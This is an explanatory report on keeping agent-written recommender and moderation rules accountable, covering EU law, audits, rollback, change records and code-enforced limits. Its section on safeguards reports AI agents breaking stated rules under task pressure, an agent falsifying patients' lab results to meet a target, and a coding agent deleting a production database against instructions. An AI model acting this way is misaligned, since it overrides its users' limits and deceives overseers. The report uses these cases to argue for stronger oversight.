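Most of these duties apply whether a person or a program wrote the rule. The DSA defines a recommender as a "fully or partially automated system" that a platform uses to suggest or order content, and places the duties on the company that provides the service. TikTok could not answer the November finding by showing that no employee had decided to send unhappy people more sad videos. Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies likewise depends on how a company makes the decision about the individual, rather than who wrote the rule.

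Machine authorship could bring more rules under the law in borderline cases. The AI Act's preamble says the Act should not cover systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons". The courier system might fall outside the Act if a manager wrote the limit of six declined orders, but that exclusion would not apply if an agent wrote it. The company could still object that a program that only counts declined orders is not AI, because it does not infer anything when it runs.

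California's law raises the same question because it covers computational processes "derived from" machine learning, data analytics or AI. It might therefore cover a dismissal rule written by an agent but not an identical rule that a manager invented and typed into a spreadsheet. No court has yet tested either interpretation, but a company that handed its rule-writing to an agent to avoid regulation could end up with more duties than before.

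None of the individual rights described here clearly entitles a user to know that a program wrote the rule. The DSA's statement of reasons covers software that detects a post or takes the decision, which is different from software that chose the limit. This omission does the volunteer little harm, because it would help to know the limit was 30 when trying to overturn the suspension, but not that an agent picked it.

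### Weekly changes and yearly audits

Yearly audits cannot cover every change. At 100 experiments a week, a platform would run about 5,200 between audits. A factor launched in February and withdrawn in June would be gone by the time auditors arrived in December. The platform has up to three months after receiving the audit report to publish it, so the public might read about the factor more than a year after its launch.

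Under the DSA, auditors judge whether the company met its duties and do not have to approve each formula. Their opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". They could ask how the video platform decides which changes need a risk assessment, then choose 50 past changes at random and check whether it followed that procedure. If none of the 50 had included a test with disabled users, the auditors would have found a serious weakness without understanding the ranking model.

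The audit rules allow for systems that keep changing. A regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, defines an audit test as including measurements and experiments on algorithmic systems. The version sent to the Council of the EU states that these systems "evolve at a fast pace" and that auditors should build the expertise to assess them.

The auditors would still depend on the company's records. A platform must keep the documents behind its risk assessments for at least three years, but it may have none for changes it decided were too small to assess, which are the kind that agents produce most.

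A different weakness of fixed descriptions is that they can remain true while the system changes completely. A platform that says it considers "how long you watch" could reward a sleeping viewer's session one month and penalise it the next. The description would be accurate both times, and users could not learn of the change from it.

Duties that apply to individual decisions work better when rules change weekly. The social network must give the volunteer the reasons for this particular suspension, so its statement has to reflect the limit that applied that day. The duty would remain just as useful if an agent changed the limit every night, provided the network recorded which version it had used.

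Regulators also do not have to wait for the audit. If disabled viewers complained in March, the Commission could ask the video platform to explain how its recommender works and how it was tested. If the platform kept a record like the journal that YouTube's agents keep, it could describe the factor and the tests the factor had passed, even if an agent had since replaced it. With only its latest formula on file, the platform could describe only the system it was running when the Commission asked.

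## Which safeguards could keep these systems controllable and accountable?

Some safeguards stop a bad change before it reaches users, and others help people find, explain and reverse it later. Both kinds are weak if the agent can ignore them, and many current limits on agents are only instructions in a prompt.

### Limits in prompts and limits in code

The instruction to YouTube's agent not to worsen a metric by more than 1% is one such sentence. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this approach "pretty please" enforcement because it works only if the model cooperates. In her example, a coding agent deleted a production database after its user had clearly told it not to change anything. The approach is common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counted 14 layers of policy in commercial agent products and found that five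 relied on the model itself for enforcement.

Agents that work for a long time without supervision seem especially likely to break written rules. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 openly available models on office tasks designed to be impossible to finish without breaking a rule. When the user stated the rule and the software kept prompting the agents to finish, they broke it in 8.5% of runs. When the same rule was in an internal document, they broke it in 43.6%. They had nearly always seen the rule first, and in 89% of a sample of these violations they had written it down before breaking it. The rates ranged from 1.0% for one model to 89.7% for another, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Unlike these tasks, most ranking work can be finished without breaking a rule.

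Targets can also lead an agent to break rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which an agent was told to invite at least 50 patients to a clinical trial, but only eligible ones. Only 30 were eligible. One model overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and called the originals data entry errors. Across 40 scenarios, the 12 models tested committed similar violations at rates ranging from 0% to 62.8% of runs.

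If the patient files had been read-only, the agent could not have changed them. A platform can likewise put its limits in software that the agent cannot edit, as Kuaishou does with its whitelist. A short program could enforce YouTube's 1% limit by reading the metric from the experiment database and blocking any launch that exceeds the limit.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined the rules in three tests of business agents and concluded that code could enforce 74% of them, nearly always with simple checks. When the rules were only in the prompt, agents broke code-enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks. Enforcing those rules in code removed a large class of violations without lowering the share of tasks completed, perhaps because a blocked agent gets feedback on its mistake and can try something else. Code can also enforce the order of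 steps, such as testing before launch. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports 100% compliance with such rules.

Code enforces only the rules written into it, and it may enforce them too strictly. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, discuss a medical test in which hand-written checks eliminated violations of the rules they covered, but they covered only 23 of 88. The paper's system, which uses a language model to translate written rules into code, covered more of the 88. It also blocked 85 of 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to write to a patient's record. The researchers measured coverage but not whether the agent could still do its job, and the blocked runs suggest it often could not. They report from their field tests that developers tend to switch off protection altogether when it is too restrictive.

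Agents can also reach the same result by different routes, so a check on an agent's direct commands will miss a command inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by checking actions in the operating system, which slowed the computer by 1.9% to 8.4%. The paper also reports that 17% of the rules in the instruction files of 64 software projects concerned reasoning or style, which the operating system cannot observe. Many of a feed's goals have the same problem. Code can stop abuse reports from rising by more than 1%, but it can't directly check whether a feed makes people feel worse about each other. A model or a person still has to judge such goals, and either may be wrong.

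### Who may change the goal

YouTube's agents can edit both the ranking model's design and its reward function. A platform could separate these permissions by letting the agent change the design within set limits, but requiring someone outside the model team to approve any change to the reward function, metrics or guardrails. This would stop an agent or a hurried engineer from redefining success as part of a batch of technical changes.

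ActPlane shows how software can enforce the separation. Rules loaded before the agent starts take priority. The agent can add stricter rules but cannot weaken the earlier ones.

This safeguard would delay valuable changes. On YouTube's watch page, the two changes to the reward raised the surface-level metric by more than any change to the optimizer or architecture did. But there were only two, so delaying each by a week would have been acceptable.

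It is also easy to change a system's goal by accident while changing its model. Meta's search-suggestion agent got some of its largest gains by changing how strictly training treated examples that led to no engagement. This is formally a change to the training procedure, but it also affects which outcomes the model is trained to favor. The separate permission should therefore cover any change to which outcomes count and by how much, wherever it appears in the code.

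Each goal also needs a named person who answers for it. An executive could answer for the decision to maximise watch time, but not realistically for 5,200 experiments a year. The company could require this person to state in writing what the goal is for, which harms would outweigh it and when to stop pursuing it. If the person left, agents would have to stop working on the goal until a successor had signed the statement. British banks have worked under a comparable system since 2016, with a named senior manager for each main area of the business.

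Naming an owner makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else is checking. But the owner may still be poorly informed, and without the power to stop a launch, they would be another person blamed for failures they had little control over.

### Slow launches and a group left behind

Gradual rollout limits how many people a bad change affects. If a platform has ten million users and gives a new formula to 1% of them first, a fault that engineers notice on the first day affects 100,000 people instead of ten million. This works well for crashes and other sudden failures. The main drawback is that changes take longer to reach everyone.

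Rollback restores the earlier version. It is quick if the company has kept the old model and put the new code behind a switch, but it can't undo everything. Some users may have left for good. The ranking model may have trained on behaviour that the bad formula encouraged, and later changes may depend on the code that engineers now want to remove.

A long-term holdout is a different safeguard, used to detect slow harm. The company keeps a random group of users on the system as it was on 1 January and compares them with everyone else at the end of the year. The comparison should include people who have stopped using the app, since driving people away is one of the harms it is meant to detect.

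A platform can also use a holdout to check whether a year of small gains was real. Adding up the results of separate launches could exaggerate the total, as it would have for Meta's search-suggestion agent. Google's long experiments on search advertising showed that people who see poor ads gradually become less likely to click on any ads. In 2015, Google engineers reported that this research had led the company to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

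The size of the group determines what the company can see. Assume that viewing time varies between users with a standard deviation of 1.5 times the average. The 95% margin of error is then roughly:

margin = 1.96 × 1.5 / √(users in the holdout)

With 100,000 users the margin is about 0.9%, so a 5% fall in viewing would be obvious, but Kuaishou's combined gain of 0.561% would be too small to detect. A million users would reduce the margin to about 0.3%, but they would miss a year of improvements, and engineers would have to keep the old system running for them.

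Even a large holdout measures only the combined effect of thousands of changes. A company could learn more by giving one group of users every new model design but none of the new reward functions. Any difference between that group and everyone else would then come mainly from the changed goals. Like an ordinary A/B test, the comparison would still miss harm that spreads to both groups.

### A record that someone can replay

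When a harm appears, people need to find out which change caused it. The invented record below is for the video platform's idle-time factor, as if someone had tested it properly.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Reward function, version 87 to version 88 |
| Author | Reward agent, version 14, using a prompt by L. Brandt |
| Approver | J. Marsh, ranking engineer |
| Goal and owner | Videos that people are glad they watched; R. Devlin |
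| Reason | The old reward favours videos left playing to people who are asleep |
| Old rule | (minutes watched + survey score) × 0.5 |
| New rule | Old rule × max(0.2, 1 − idle minutes / 60) |
| Exceptions | No reduction if accessibility settings are on. Sessions with no idle record are left out of training |
| Alternatives | 64 other candidates tested on stored data, three of them also on users |
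| Tests | Two live tests of 14 days on 1% of users. Satisfaction +1.4% (±0.9), then +1.1% (±0.9). No rise in abuse reports |
| Affected groups | Accessibility settings on: viewing −18% (±7) in the first test, +1% (±7) in the second, after the exception was added |
| Not tested | Disabled people who do not use the settings; people who play videos as background sound |
| Expiry date | 1 September 2027, unless Marsh and Devlin both renew it |
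| How to reverse | Turn off the switch, restore the ranking model of 28 February and exclude sessions recorded under version 88 from training |
| Stored copies | Code, prompt, model weights and test data |

The number of alternatives matters because some of the best score among 65 candidates is probably due to luck. The "not tested" row gives people a starting point for complaints. The expiry date reverses the usual default, since the factor is removed unless someone defends it. But removing an old factor can be risky if newer code relies on it, so engineers would have to test the removal too.

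Kuaishou's agents already keep some of this information. The instructions printed in *AgentX* (2026) require a launch record with the objective, the modified files, the test settings and the expected impact. They do not require an expiry date or the name of the person who approved the change.

To reproduce a past decision, an investigator needs the exact rule, model and input data, not just a summary. McCubbins, in *Computational Environments as Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, therefore recommends storing copies of the data as well as the code, at least for a limited time. It can also be hard to establish which version of a model made a decision. Kuaishou, for example, trains its production models continuously on new data, so the weights that ranked a feed in the morning may have changed by the evening.

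Storage is affordable if the company chooses which records to keep. Scoring 2,000 candidate posts on 60 predictions each for one feed produces 120,000 numbers, or about half a megabyte. At 50 million feeds a day, that is roughly 24 terabytes daily, but keeping one feed in a thousand would take only 24 gigabytes. Suspensions are much rarer and matter more to the people involved, so the company could keep the full evidence for each one. A larger archive also means more personal data to protect and eventually delete.

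### Changes approved in advance

If people had to approve every change individually, agents would lose much of their speed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a partial solution for medical software, called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes its future changes in the plan when it applies to sell a device, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

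The plan has three parts:

- a description of each change and the reason for it
- a protocol for developing and testing the change, with the pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) adds that a plan covering several changes should include a table showing which parts of the protocol apply to each change. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, which also covers the 2024 draft, says that a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications" and that it becomes part of the device's authorization.

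For example, the manufacturer of software that detects strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The protocol could require the new version to find at least 95% of the strokes in scans it was not trained on. If it found 94%, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan.

A plan for the video platform might look like this:

| Change | Allowed without fresh approval? |
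|---|---|
| Retuning a number in the reward | Yes, within 20% of the value approved in January, if no tested group loses more than 1% |
| A new optimizer or architecture | Yes, if predictions are at least as accurate for every tested group |
| A new signal in the reward | No |
| Any edit to the tests, metrics or guardrails | No |

The first limit is measured from January's value so that small changes can't compound past it. If each change could instead move a number by 10% from its latest value, ten increases could multiply it by 2.6 without breaking the rule.

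A plan like this would require fresh approval for new kinds of change while letting routine ones through. This might not limit the gains much, because YouTube's agent gained at least as much by retuning four existing numbers, which would need no fresh approval, as by adding a new factor.

The precedent is less reassuring in other ways. The FDA can refuse to authorize a device, whereas a platform that approves its own plan can make that plan as broad as it likes. A medical device also has a fairly clear measure of success, such as the share of strokes it finds. The FDA's guidance sets out a procedure but contains no evidence that devices with plans harm fewer patients. A plan also can't protect a group that its writers didn't think to include in testing.

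### Proving which rule was applied

Records are useful only if the company has not altered them. Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed using cryptography to let outsiders check this without trusting the company. The case of the volunteer suspended after posting 34 links to flood warnings shows how this could work.

1. On Monday, the social network writes down its rule, "suspend any account that posts more than 30 links in a day", and adds a long random number.
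2. It runs the text and the number through a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of characters. This string is the commitment.
3. The network publishes the commitment in a dated public log that it cannot edit.
4. On Wednesday, its software suspends the volunteer. The network publishes a second commitment, this time to the data it used, including the count of 34 links.
5. The volunteer complains. The network gives an auditor the rule, the data and both random numbers, and the auditor runs them through the same hash function.
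6. If the results match the published strings, the auditor knows that the network has not changed the rule or the data since it made the commitments. The auditor then applies the rule to the data and checks that it produces a suspension.

The network cannot later pass off a new rule as the original, because finding another rule that produces the same string is practically impossible. The random number keeps the limit secret. Without it, a spammer could run the sentence through the function with every limit from 1 to 100 and see which one matched.

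If the network does not want to show the rule even to an auditor, it can supply a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule gives this result for the committed data, without revealing either. Such proofs are practical for a simple limit on links, but for a large ranking model they would take far more computing than the decision itself.

Commitments catch secret exceptions and rules invented after the fact, but they don't prevent a rule that is bad for everyone. An agent could choose a worse limit every night, and the network could faithfully commit to each one. Commitments also cannot show that the volunteer posted 34 links. McCubbins broadens this objection, pointing out that a decision depends on how a system collects, cleans and moves its data as well as on the algorithm. He also argues that every new system would need its own cryptographic design, which would be a serious burden for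 a company that changes its systems weekly.

### Checks from outside

Auditors can study a platform without its help by creating test accounts. If two accounts differ in only one respect but get very different feeds, that difference probably affects what the platform shows them. In 2023 Amnesty International ran automated accounts that posed as 13-year-olds with an interest in mental health. After five to six hours, almost half the videos TikTok showed them were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times the rate for accounts without that interest. The method is cheap and easy to repeat, but automated accounts do not watch videos exactly as teenagers do, and a platform that recognises test accounts could treat them differently.

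Data from real users avoids that problem. The Stanford-led study of X, for example, could compare people's feeds with the values they reported. But volunteers may differ from other users, and auditors can rarely tell from feeds alone which rule caused a pattern. The company's own experiments would be better evidence, because the company assigns users to versions at random. An auditor could ask for the results for disabled users even if the company had looked only at the average.

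Code access lets auditors check specific claims, as Bekavac and Mayer did with X's labels for political leaning. Without the production weights, however, auditors can see from the code what the system could do but often can't tell what it actually does.

The three methods work best together. Test accounts that run every week might show that sad videos doubled on 12 March. The auditor could then ask for the records of every change launched that week and rerun the likely causes.

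### Regulating the environment

Most of these safeguards depend on someone remembering to use them. McCubbins argues that regulators should pay less attention to individual algorithms and more to the environment in which they run. He reasons that governments control officials by imposing procedures that every decision must follow, as well as by examining decisions one at a time.

He proposes requiring government agencies to run their algorithms on shared infrastructure. A central body would approve software components before anyone used them. The infrastructure would track where data came from, keep old versions and store policies as code. A program called the policy runner would check every job against those policies and stop any job that broke one.

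On a platform, the equivalent would be a launch system that rejects any ranking change unless it has a goal owner, has been tested on the required groups and can be reversed. This approach suits machine-written rules because nobody has to predict what the next rule will be. It would also apply to engineers' changes, so nobody would need to argue about who wrote a line of code.

McCubbins admits that his system would be expensive and slow to build, that agencies would struggle to hire the specialists, and that translating policies into code involves subjective choices. His design is an untested sketch. Central approval of every component would also be hard to impose on private companies whose systems have little in common. A regulator could more realistically specify what a launch system must block, then test the system by submitting changes it should block.

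### When the paperwork looks perfect

Companies may meet all these requirements without becoming more careful. A language model can write a convincing reason, list some affected groups and draft the approval, so that a person only has to click. Approval without a comment was already common at the software company that set out to double its developers' output with AI. More forms could make this worse, because reviewers would have less time to think about the change itself. Kuaishou's coding score, which counts human intervention as a defect, gives people another reason to approve changes without intervening.

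The launch system can make some fields harder to fake. It could copy test results from the experiment database, so that neither the agent nor the engineer types them. It could also check the instructions for reversing a change by using them to reverse it on a small group. But software can't tell whether an answer of "none" under "affected groups" is honest.

A company can test whether its reviewers' sign-offs are meaningful. Over a year, it could add 20 deliberately flawed changes to the review queue, each with tidy paperwork, and block them from launching even if reviewers approved them. The reviewers' approval would be meaningful if they caught 18 of these changes, but mostly a formality if they caught four. Auditors could also ask for the number to assess the review process.
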